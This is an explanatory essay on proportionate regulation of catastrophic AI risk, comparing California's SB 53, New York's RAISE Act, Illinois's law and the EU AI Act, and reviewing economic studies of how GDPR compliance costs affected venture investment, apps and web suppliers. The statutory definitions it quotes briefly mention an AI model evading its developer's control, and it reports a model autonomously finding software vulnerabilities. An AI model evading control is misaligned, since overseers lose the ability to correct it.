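# Proportionate AI Regulation for Catastrophic Risk, and the Danger of GDPR-Style Compliance Burdens

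## What proportionate regulation of catastrophic AI risk means

Proportionate regulation of catastrophic AI risk aims to guard against disasters that advanced AI could help cause, without burdening developers more than the danger warrants. Most of the law on the subject is recent, and the first US statute of this kind dates from September 2025. Legislators in Europe and the American states disagree about who these laws should cover and how much they should require.

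### Frontier models and the disasters in view

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks, from writing code to analysing scientific results. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, uses "frontier model" for the most capable of these. Legislators needed something they could measure, so the American state laws identify frontier models by the computation used to train them and set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

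Few organisations can build such a model. An analysis of California's bill for the state legislature quotes a supporting statement that the companies concerned spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says that developers also need technical expertise and access to computing resources. But KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) expects that the number of companies and models above the legal thresholds could rise rapidly by 2030.

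California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident in which a frontier model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. It therefore excludes a biased hiring tool, however many applicants the tool treats unfairly. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat this definition almost word for word.

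The idea of writing law for these models alone predates the statutes. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the early case for it. The paper argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly in a new model and go unnoticed by its developer, that the developer cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and that models can spread quickly, which lets people get around the safeguards. It therefore proposed that governments set up a process for writing safety standards, require reports that show regulators what developers are doing, and enforce the standards, possibly through licences. It left the choice of enforcement open and warned against both overregulating and moving too slowly.

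Two features of that paper still shape the debate. It defined frontier models by what they might be able to do, because many of its proposed safeguards had to apply before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous, and it acknowledged that this definition was too imprecise for a statute. It also said that the models then in use did not appear to have the capabilities it warned about. That assessment is now dated. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own, according to CSIS. The paper's contributors in 2023 included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, who brought inside knowledge to the proposal and whose employers had an interest in what it recommended.

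### The laws

Four statutes recur in the debate. The EU's AI Act is by far the widest, covering ordinary uses of AI as well as the largest models. The three American laws are similar to one another, and California's SB 53 was the model for the other two. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. New York's legislature had passed a more demanding bill a few months earlier, but Governor Kathy Hochul objected to its "broad compliance obligations" in the signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act follows California's. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the weaker version to a conflict between pressure from the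 technology industry and sponsors who wanted stronger rules. Illinois then added an annual independent audit, which Dougherty (2026) reported as the first such requirement in the country.

| Law | Adopted | Takes effect | Whom it mainly binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | In stages; duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Firms that supply or use AI in listed sensitive areas; developers of general-purpose models |
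| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers, with most duties on the large ones |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed 19 December 2025; amendments signed 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | Annual outside audits from 1 January 2028 | As in California |

### Three senses of proportionality

In EU law, "proportionate" has a technical meaning. Article 5 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (2020) makes proportionality a condition on how the Union uses its powers, and courts apply it in three steps. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) sets out these steps for AI. A measure must be suitable, meaning that it achieves its aim to at least a minimal degree. It must also be necessary, meaning that no less restrictive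 measure would work as well, and balanced, meaning that its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

In Mougan and colleagues' worked example, a regulator wants to know whether a model could help a criminal find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. One test, HonestCyberEval, takes little effort to run because it points the model to the faulty code. A model that fails even with that help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but a pass is only weak evidence of danger. BountyBench is closer to the working conditions of security experts but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most vulnerabilities and appears to be the most burdensome. Each test can reach some level of informativeness with less burden than the other two, so all three can pass the necessity step, and the regulator chooses among them at the balancing step. A regulator might require HonestCyberEval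 first and move to the more burdensome tests only if the results look worrying. Mougan and colleagues would also weigh the burden against the size of the developer. They concede that there is no settled method yet for comparing how informative different tests are, so regulators would have to rely a good deal on judgement.

In a second sense, used by economists, a rule is proportionate if its total benefits exceed its total costs. This is stricter than the balancing step as the EU's Court of Justice applies it. Wolters Kluwer's *Proportionality stricto sensu and the need for an autonomous EU rule-of-law review* quotes the court as asking whether disadvantages are "wholly disproportionate to the advantages", and a rule whose costs slightly exceed its benefits would pass that test. The glossary entry in *Proportionality*, from ACA-Europe, an association of Europe's highest administrative courts,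 is closer to the economic sense because it requires the benefit to exceed the harm.

The expected benefit of a rule to prevent a catastrophe is the amount by which it lowers the probability of the catastrophe, multiplied by the loss the catastrophe would cause. Experts disagree about the probability, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge, so this benefit is hard to calculate. Ignoring cost also causes problems. The European Commission's draft of the AI Act told providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) argued that this was unworkable and inconsistent with the Commission's promise of minimum necessary requirements. A duty with no stated limit lets each firm decide when to stop reducing risk without having to justify the decision. The paper argued instead for a standard of reasonableness, which would make firms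 set out the costs and benefits behind that decision.

In the third sense, duties rise with risk. The AI Act sorts uses of AI into four tiers, which *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm Under the EU AI Act* lists as prohibited, tightly regulated, subject to transparency duties, and largely unregulated. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the law merely encourages voluntary codes of conduct for the lowest tier. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, endorses this method but argues that the Act departs from it in important places. The California and New York statutes similarly refer to developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

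A law can be proportionate in one of the three senses but not in another. It may grade its duties carefully by risk and still fail the necessity step, because it demands paperwork that a shorter form could replace with no loss of safety. It may also do more good than harm overall while ruining a small firm that posed little danger.

### How many firms, and how much from each

People arguing about AI law often conflate how many firms a law covers with how much it requires of each. Total compliance cost is roughly the number of firms covered multiplied by the cost to each, so a law can cost an industry little overall and still be very demanding for the few companies it covers. Here, "narrow" and "broad" describe how many firms a law covers, and "light" and "heavy" describe how much it requires of them.

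California's SB 53 is narrow and light. It applies only to frontier developers, and its most extensive duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, and notify the state of serious incidents. They don't need government approval to release a model. Illinois's law is as narrow but somewhat heavier, because it requires an audit.

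SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was narrow in scope but heavy in its requirements. It covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million, along with some expensive modified versions. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also would have placed duties on auditors and the operators of computing clusters. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome at the time.

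The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are broad and heavy. They cover medical devices and software for hiring, credit scoring and education, and they require documentation and quality management before a product can be sold. Some products also need outside approval first. Utah's law is broad but light. According to Bommasani and colleagues, it requires chatbots in a variety of applications to identify themselves as synthetic.

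The history of SB 1047 shows how easily the question of which models a law covers gets confused with the question of how much it demands. Companies fought the bill largely over its demands, such as the shutdown duty. Newsom objected to its coverage in his veto message, warning that a focus on the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones might prove as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations and differs from SB 1047 mainly in that it demands less of developers.

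### Who wants what

Supporters of a narrow frontier law want legislators to deal with the worst dangers and leave most other AI alone. An article in City Journal (2024), the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, said a smarter law than the AI Act would "narrowly regulate for truly catastrophic risks". It argued that existing anti-discrimination law was sufficient for hiring software, and it praised the Act's extra scrutiny of the largest general-purpose models. Anthropic has proposed transparency rules that would apply only to the largest developers. In Britain, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) favours requirements tied to training computation, arguing that strict and broad rules could deny people the benefits of AI without much reducing global risk.

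The EU's legislators favor broad law. An AI system that screens job applicants or scores borrowers can violate someone's rights without causing a catastrophe, and they considered that reason enough to regulate such systems in the AI Act. Colorado's legislature took a similar view when it placed a duty of care on firms that develop or use AI to make decisions about people. It is possible to support both broad law and frontier rules. Anderljung and colleagues wanted frontier rules to be part of a wider policy and called for urgent action on the harms of existing systems.

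The Trump administration comes closest to wanting no new AI law, though it opposes state laws more than a federal one. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation", and an executive order that December set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light national law that would displace state ones. After Mythos it briefly considered reviewing the most capable models before release, and in June it settled on a voluntary scheme, according to CSIS.

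Others want strict control over a small number of developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers who submit to oversight may train potentially risky frontier systems, and suggests making access to the newest AI chips depend on taking part. It describes the burden on industry as low because so few companies would face it. That is true of the total burden, but the burden on each company could still be heavy. OpenAI itself advocated licences for powerful models in 2023.

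### The GDPR and the worry about it

Critics of broad AI law often point to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which has applied since 25 May 2018. It covers almost any organisation in the EU that handles information about identifiable people, from a multinational to a dental practice, as well as foreign firms that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. An organisation needs a legal ground, such as consent or a contract, for each use of personal data. It must tell people what it does with their data and let them see it, correct it and in many cases have it deleted.

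To support these rights, organisations generally have to keep records of how they process data, assess high-risk processing in advance, and notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach that endangers people's rights. Some must also appoint a data protection officer. The most serious violations carry fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR is very broad and imposes many duties, though it seldom requires permission in advance.

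Some fear that AI law will repeat the GDPR's pattern of imposing costs that large companies can absorb and small ones cannot. The economist Raghuram Rajan, in Chicago Booth Review's *AI Doesn't Need One-Size-Fits-All Regulation* (2025), wrote that the European way "burdens fledgling companies with the costs of regulatory compliance" before anyone knows what the technology can do. Rajan was criticising the AI Act and did not mention the GDPR, but the complaint is the same. Rajan also did not want regulators simply to wait, because an industry that grows large before the rules arrive will be strong enough to shape them. While the technology is young, Rajan would tolerate chatbots that spread falsehoods or discriminate. It is harder to tolerate an error that kills more than 50 people, and the concern about fledgling companies hardly applies to one with $500 million in revenue.

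## How compliance duties can reduce innovation

Rajan's complaint about fledgling companies assumes that compliance costs stop some firms from building products. A law can have this effect without banning anything, because it changes the sums a firm does before it starts. In simplified form, a firm builds a product if

pV / (1 + r)^t > D + C

Here V is the product's value if it succeeds, p is the chance that it does, t is the number of years until launch, and r is the yearly return that investors demand. The firm pays the development cost, D, and the compliance cost, C, at the start.

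Suppose a start-up has an idea with a 50% chance of being worth $10 million when it launches in two years. If investors want a return of 25% a year, the expected payoff is worth $3.2 million today. Development costs $2.5 million, which leaves an expected gain of $700,000. A law that adds $500,000 in compliance costs would cut the gain to $200,000, and a law that delays the launch by a year would cut it to $60,000. The firm would still go ahead in either case. A law that does both would turn the gain into a loss of $440,000. The firm would then drop the idea, and people outside it may never hear of the product.

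### Fixed costs

Some duties, such as reading the statute, setting up a records system and answering the regulator's letters, cost about the same whatever the size of the firm. Suppose they cost $400,000 a year. That is 20% of revenue for a firm earning $2 million, 0.08% for one earning $500 million and 0.004% for one earning $10 billion. If the smallest firm had a 15% profit margin before this cost, it would lose money. A large firm can also spread the cost over many products.

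Among American firms, the share of wages spent on compliance rises with size up to about 500 employees, then falls. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) rated 19,636 job tasks by how closely they relate to regulation and combined the ratings with wage data from about 1.2 million workplaces. From 2002 to 2014, the average firm spent 1.34% to 3.33% of its wage bill on regulatory tasks, depending on how broadly those are defined. At the peak, the share was 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest.

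Trebbi and colleagues attribute the decline above 500 employees to fixed costs, since large firms can hand the work to specialists. Below 500, the share is lower because many rules exempt small firms. The $400,000 example therefore describes a law with no exemptions. The estimates leave out the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up systems, which a new firm cannot avoid.

### French firms near 50 employees

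Exempting small firms spares them the fixed cost but gives them a reason not to grow. French labour law adds many duties when a firm reaches 50 employees. The firm must create a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, set up a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used this threshold in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* to estimate how much the duties reduce innovation in France. They matched patents to tax records from 1994 to 2007 for 182,347 firms that had between 10 and 100 employees when the records began.

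The share of firms with at least one patent rises almost in a straight line with employment, drops just below 50 employees, and then rises again more slowly. The paper calls this drop an "innovation valley". A firm with 48 employees that invents something successful may need to hire, and reaching 50 employees would bring the new duties, so the invention is worth less to it.

Firms near the threshold might be unusual in other ways, so a second test followed 20,640 exporting manufacturers over time to measure how they responded to changes in foreign demand. For example, a French firm that already sold cars to China in 2000 gained from the later boom in Chinese car buying. On average, a 10% larger market raised patenting by about 1.1%, and larger firms tended to respond more. But the response fell sharply among firms with 45 to 49 employees. This is better evidence than the valley alone because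 it compares how firms reacted to changes in demand that they had not caused.

Aghion and colleagues then used a model to extend the analysis from these firms to the whole economy. It treats the duties as a tax, τ, on the profits of firms above the threshold. In the model, patenting rises less steeply with size above the threshold than below it, and the ratio of the two slopes equals (1 − τ)^(1/(η − 1)), where η measures how quickly research becomes more expensive as a firm does more of it. The measured ratio was 0.949. With η set at 1.5, a value from earlier research, (1 − τ)² equals 0.949 and the tax is about 2.6%.

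A tax of that size lowers total innovation by 5.7% in the model, enough to cut annual growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%. About 80% of the loss comes from existing firms innovating less at a given size, and little of it from firms staying small. The 5.7% is much less certain than the valley. The loss is 9.2% with η at 1.3 and 2.9% with η at 2. It also depends heavily on statistical error in the two slopes, and the middle half of the simulated estimates runs from about 1% to 10.5%.

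The lost patents were mostly minor. Among the 10% of patents that later inventors cited most, the dip below 50 employees is barely visible, and firms near the threshold did not respond significantly less than others to new demand. An improvement that takes a firm from 49 employees to 51 may not be worth the extra duties, but a breakthrough that takes it far past 50 still is. When the model allows for both kinds of innovation, the loss shrinks only slightly, to 5.3%. An earlier study that compared multinationals' patents across countries found instead that employment protection reduced radical innovation but not incremental innovation. Aghion and colleagues also measured only the costs of the duties, which they note may benefit workers. A revenue threshold such as the $500 million line in American frontier laws could likewise discourage a developer just below it from growing, but only weakly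 if the duties are light.

### Delay before release

A delay postpones revenue while the firm keeps paying salaries, and it uses up the life of any patent. The best evidence comes from medical devices, because many of them need a regulator's approval before sale. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first device of a new kind spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in American approval than the devices that followed it. Stern estimated that such a delay costs more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Small firms were less likely to be the pioneers, which is consistent with waiting being harder for firms short of money.

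*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) studies what happened when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) moved established types of medical device into a less strictly regulated class. An industry survey it cites puts the average cost of approval at $75 million in the strictest class, and at $24 million plus a ten-month delay in the middle one. Moving from the strictest class to the middle one raised patent filings and submissions to the FDA by 140% to 315% relative to comparable devices, with the largest increases among small, inexperienced firms. Serious adverse events did not rise significantly. Because reclassification reduces both cost and delay, these results cannot show how much delay matters by itself. They also concern products whose faults were already well understood.

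*The European Medical Device Ecosystem* reports that certifying a medical device or diagnostic test under EU rules takes a median of roughly 17 to 22 months. Preliminary review and issuing certificates, which involve no testing, take up a substantial share of that time. These figures come from an industry survey that nobody has independently audited.

### Vague standards

A firm that is unsure what a law requires may do more than it has to. Suppose it doesn't know whether it must run a second round of tests that costs $100,000. It sees a 10% chance that the regulator will decide the tests were required and fine it $2 million for skipping them. The expected fine of $200,000 exceeds the cost of the tests, so the firm runs them even though they are probably not required.

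Vague rules can also drive careful firms out of a market. *Stuck in translation* reports interviews about digital health in which participants described drug companies holding back while start-ups entered the market, some without contacting a regulator first. One start-up's chief executive had heard from other founders that it was best to avoid heavily regulated routes. If this pattern is common, unclear rules reduce safety as well as innovation. *The Challenges of Balancing AI Compliance and Technological Innovations in Critical Sectors* (2026), a literature review, lists unclear guidelines among the main barriers for smaller AI firms, along with documentation duties that delay products. The review collects reports of these barriers but does not measure their size.

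### Staff, investors and customers

Compliance also takes up the time of people who would otherwise do research. The engineers who built a model are often the only ones who can document it, so hiring a lawyer does not free them. In *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024) tested a related shift in spending. They showed more than a thousand American managers randomly chosen proposals for AI regulation and asked about their plans. Managers who read about regulation intended to adopt less AI, and planned to spend more on AI strategy, including ethics, and less on training employees and buying AI software. These were stated intentions, and most of the spending was on using AI rather than inventing it.

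Investors may react before a firm has spent anything on compliance. If they fear that a law will block or delay a product, they demand a higher return or put their money elsewhere, and a start-up with no revenue cannot replace the lost funding. A long approval process makes this worse because it increases the outside money a firm needs, as Rogers points out. Economists have tested this most directly by studying venture investment after the GDPR took effect.

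The last way compliance duties can reduce innovation is through contracts. A bank that must document its AI systems will ask its software supplier for test results, audit rights and a promise to cover any fines. The supplier may be a ten-person company that the law exempts, but it has to accept these terms or lose the customer, so the exemption protects it less than it appears to.

There is little evidence on this mechanism, and the closest work is theoretical. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models the provider of a language model and the firms that build on it. In its analysis, a minimum standard for the firms never lowers the provider's spending on safety and can raise it. But if the standard is too strict, the firms may stop using the language model. An overly strict standard for the provider can also drive it from the market.

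### How regulation can help innovation

Clear rules counteract several of these effects. Stern found that approval times depended little on how novel a device's technology was, but fell meaningfully once the FDA published objective guidelines. This suggests that much of the pioneers' delay came from confusion about what to submit, which a regulator can fix without lowering its standards.

Investors may value such clarity too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which argues for AI regulation, cites a study of Britain's "regulatory sandbox", which lets financial start-ups test products under a regulator's supervision. Firms in the scheme raised 15% more funding and were 50% more likely to raise capital. This is good evidence for supervised entry, but weak evidence about the effects of a law that only adds duties. The paper also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors called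 regulatory clarity the main catalyst for growth, but the survey was about digital assets, not AI.

A second argument is that regulation raises demand by making buyers trust a product. Lucilla Sioli, head of the European Commission's AI Office, makes this argument for AI in a remark quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025). The best evidence again comes from medicine. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) compares the US and EU markets for coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold arteries open. The US required much more testing. American doctors had 11 stents to choose from on average, compared with 39 in the EU, and got new ones 10 months later.

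European doctors could use many stents while American trials of them were still under way. Use of those stents rose and became steadier as the trials went on, while use of stents outside the trials did neither. Grennan and Town estimate that longer testing before sale would have raised the total benefit to European buyers and makers by 5% to 8%. They could not statistically distinguish American policy from the best possible one. Their result is compatible with Rogers's, since buyers learn more from strict testing of a new high-risk device than of a familiar one. The result also depends on doctors learning something from the tests, which they would not do from paperwork that only a regulator reads.

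The most ambitious argument is the Porter hypothesis. In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995), Porter and van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental standards push firms to find better methods, and that the savings can offset the cost of complying. Economists now distinguish a weak version, in which regulation prompts innovation, from a strong version, in which firms also become more productive or profitable.

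Support is fairly good for the weak version of the Porter hypothesis, that regulation prompts innovation. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) pooled 58 papers and found that environmental regulation generally increased green innovation. Support is weaker for the strong version, that this innovation more than offsets the cost of compliance. In a reply to Porter and van der Linde, Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney compared the $102 billion the United States spent on pollution control in 1992 with estimated savings of less than $2 billion, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*. A 2008 study by Lanoie and colleagues tested both versions and found that regulation raised research spending but worsened business performance overall, according to *The impact of environmental regulation on innovation and international competitiveness*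 (2024). The OECD calls the evidence inconclusive, with results that differ between firms, industries and countries.

Even the weak version does not imply that total innovation rises, because a firm may pay for cleaner technology by cutting other research. The same could happen with AI. According to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of industry studies, employees often cite existing or expected regulation to win funding for responsible AI work. That funding helps safety research, but it may come from a product team's budget.

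### Telling the channels apart

A fall in the number of new products after a law takes effect could come from any of the harmful channels, and a rise from any of the helpful ones. Identifying which channels are responsible requires more detailed measurements.

| Channel | What to measure | Pattern that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | Compliance spending by firm size, with set-up costs counted separately | Losses fall mainly on small firms without an exemption |
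| Size thresholds | Number of firms and patents at each size | Firms bunch, and innovation dips, just below the line |
| Delay | Dates when products are ready and when they launch | Losses grow with the wait among firms with similar compliance bills |
| Vague standards | Spending and launches before and after a regulator publishes guidance | Spending falls and launches rise while the duties stay the same |
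| Diverted staff | Hours that researchers spend on compliance | Research output falls while headcount holds steady |
| Investors | Funding by date and by exposure to the law | Funding falls before firms start paying to comply |
| Contracts | Terms that regulated customers impose on exempt suppliers | Costs rise most for suppliers that sell mainly to regulated customers |
| Trust | Sales of regulated products and of similar unregulated ones | Demand shifts towards the regulated products |
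| Porter hypothesis | Research spending by type, and profits | Total research rises; in the strong version, profits or productivity rise too |

These comparisons work only if the change leaves some firms or products unaffected, such as French firms with fewer than 50 employees or devices that the FDA left in their old class. The observer would also have to weigh products by their value, since losing many small improvements may matter less than losing one breakthrough. A record of the projects that firms considered and dropped, with their reasons at the time, would be the hardest evidence to collect.

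## What studies of the GDPR found

Economists who study the GDPR rely mostly on indirect evidence, such as counts of investment deals, apps in a store, third-party software on websites, and data stored in the cloud. The law took effect across the EU on 25 May 2018, so a sudden change around that date is easy to spot, but its cause is harder to establish. CNIL (2025), the French data-protection regulator, points out that a sound estimate needs a policy that has reached its full effect and some way of knowing what would have happened without it. The GDPR applies so widely that few unaffected firms are left for comparison.

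Reviews of this research mostly find that the law harmed firms or innovation. Johnson (2024) surveyed the economic literature five years after the GDPR took effect and concluded that the law raised firms' costs, cut their revenue and profits, and slowed the entry of new firms. Martin and von Grafenstein reviewed only the effects on innovation in *Innovation and the GDPR* (2026). They expected modest effects and gave their paper the working title "Much Ado about Little?", but they concluded from the evidence that the law significantly harms European innovation, even after rejecting several of the most widely discussed studies.

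### Venture investment

The best-known results concern venture capital, which is money invested in young firms in return for a share of them. *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) tracked technology deals in the EU, the United States and the rest of the world from 2014 to 2019. After May 2018, the monthly number of deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the US.

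The comparison with the US is central to the method, which economists call difference-in-differences. It takes the change in a group that the law affected and removes the change in a group that it did not affect. In simplified form,

effect = (E₁ / E₀) ÷ (U₁ / U₀) − 1

E and U are monthly deals in the EU and the US, and 0 and 1 mark the periods before and after the law. The method gets its name because taking logarithms turns the divisions into subtractions. Suppose that deals rose from 100 to 105 a month in the EU and from 100 to 142 in the US. European investment grew, but the method gives a fall of 26.1% relative to the US, because 1.05 ÷ 1.42 is 0.739. These numbers are invented, but the same point applies to the real ones, since venture investment in the EU kept growing until 2021, according to Martin and von Grafenstein.

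The method assumes that deals in the EU and the US would have followed parallel trends without the law. Charts by Jia and colleagues support this assumption, showing no noticeable difference in trend before the EU enacted the GDPR in 2016. The method can also count one deal twice. If an American investor backs a firm in Boston instead of one in Berlin, the EU loses a deal and the US gains one, so the gap grows by two. But comparing the EU with countries other than the US showed a similarly large drop, so double counting is probably not the main explanation.

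Venture investment fell most in the kinds of deals the GDPR was most likely to affect. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by the original study's publisher, reports drops of about 31% for ventures that rely on data, 30.3% for firms up to three years old and 34% for early-stage deals. Deals with consumer-facing start-ups had already declined between 2016 and 2018, which suggests that some investors acted before firms had to comply. Across all ventures, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* found much smaller effects in those two years than after the rollout. The drop was largest in the first six months after May 2018, and part of it lasted into 2019.

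Relative to the US, deals with investors from outside the EU fell most, by 22.2%, compared with 15.8% for investors from another EU country and 12.1% for investors from the start-up's own country. Jia and colleagues suggest that local investors knew more about how regulators would enforce the law and what compliance would cost. If so, uncertainty about the law contributed to the decline, in addition to the cost of complying. First funding rounds fell by 17.8%.

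Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) tested the finding more strictly in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment*. Their "triple-difference" design also compares industries that depend heavily on personal data with those that depend on it less, in both Europe and the US, so a shock that hit all European start-ups equally would cancel out. Funding rounds with American investors and no EU participants still fell by 19.2% in the data-dependent European industries.

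An earlier draft found a 20.63% fall in EU deals led by US investors. Deals by EU investors fell by 12.98%, which was not statistically significant, as the trade publication PPC Land reported. The evidence that American investors pulled back is therefore stronger than the evidence that European start-ups lost a quarter of their deals. A lost deal is also not always a loss to the public. Some of these start-ups may have planned to use personal data in ways the law's drafters wanted to stop, and counting deals does not separate them from the rest.

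### Apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. The store held 2.8 million of these apps at the end of 2017 and almost a million fewer a year later. About 100,000 apps disappeared in a normal quarter, but the figure reached 600,000 around the time the GDPR took effect. The number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

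The study had no real control group. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers disappeared. For developers in six distant countries, including India, Japan and Israel, the figure ranged from 37.7% to 50%. Either developers around the world reacted to a European law or something else was causing apps to disappear everywhere. Janßen and colleagues favour the first explanation, noting that 29.7% of apps that asked for access to sensitive information disappeared within one quarter, compared with 15.6% of apps that did not ask.

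Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps*, favour the second explanation. Google was removing old and low-quality apps at the time, and they argue that separating the effect of this purge from that of the law requires data that Google holds. Martin and von Grafenstein share their doubts, noting that Apple's store saw no similar exodus and that Europe accounts for less than 18% of the Play Store's app revenue. The difference between apps with and without access to sensitive information does not settle the question either, because Google had also threatened to remove apps that asked for such access without a privacy policy. Whatever the cause, the apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3.3% of usage.

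The fall in new apps could matter much more, because developers can't easily tell which apps will succeed. If they could, higher costs would deter only apps that few people wanted, whereas if success were pure luck, the number of hits would fall by the same proportion as the number of new apps. The data are closer to the second case. The number of new apps fell by 47.2%, and the number that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%. Janßen and colleagues combined these results with a model of how readily users switch between apps, and estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps, not counting any privacy gains that users do not notice.

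The evidence for this finding is stronger than for the one about disappearing apps, because the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's purge did not affect. But the GDPR applied to both stores, so we cannot use Apple's to estimate what would have happened without the law. The number of new apps had already begun to fall in both stores before May 2018. In Google's, it went from about 200,000 a quarter in 2016 and 2017 to about 60,000 in 2020. Developers may have anticipated the law, as Janßen and colleagues think, or the market may have become crowded. If the GDPR caused only half of the fall, the loss to consumers would be roughly half as large.

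The same researchers surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019, and the results are the closest thing to a record of abandoned projects. One in seven developers had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These answers show that the law stopped some products, but not that it stopped half of them. The survey may have undercounted, because it missed developers who had left the market and ideas that nobody had started to build.

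### Websites and their suppliers

Most websites load software from other companies, for example to show advertisements or count visitors. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded which of these suppliers more than 27,000 leading websites used. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the sites' use of these suppliers fell by 15% for EU visitors. The sites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and market concentration, a measure of how far a few firms dominate the market, rose by 17%.

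Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, found the same pattern in a larger sample. They recorded the requests that more than 110,000 websites made to outside companies, from 12 months before the law took effect to 6 months after. Websites reduced their use of outside technology, even where the GDPR did not legally bind them. All suppliers lost business, but Google lost relatively less and gained market share in advertising and in analytics (measuring what visitors do).

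Two teams using separate data found that the market for websites' suppliers became more concentrated after the GDPR. One possible explanation is that a website responsible for how its suppliers use data may feel safer with a large supplier, which would be an instance of the contract channel. The finding shows that large suppliers did better than small ones, but it doesn't show that the GDPR made them better off than before.

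Much of the effect was also temporary. By the end of 2018, overall changes in supplier use and concentration had faded, although Johnson and colleagues found that the law's impact persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators had scrutinised most. Martin and von Grafenstein estimated that the drop in advertising technology shrank from about 24% initially to about 6% at the end of the year. A study ending in summer 2018 would therefore have greatly overstated the lasting change.

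### Data, computing and profits

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used seven years of records from a global cloud-computing provider, which rents out data storage and processing power. After the GDPR, the provider's EU customers stored 26% less data and did 15% less processing relative to comparable US customers. These are relative declines; European demand for cloud services quadrupled between the second quarters of 2018 and 2022, according to Martin and von Grafenstein.

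Demirer and colleagues then estimated that data would have to become 22% more expensive for firms to cut back in this way. They found that total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because data play a small part in production. These results imply that data make up very roughly 0.5% to 3% of those costs. Even a sharp increase in the price of data would then barely affect the average firm in the sample, though it could ruin a business that relies heavily on data.

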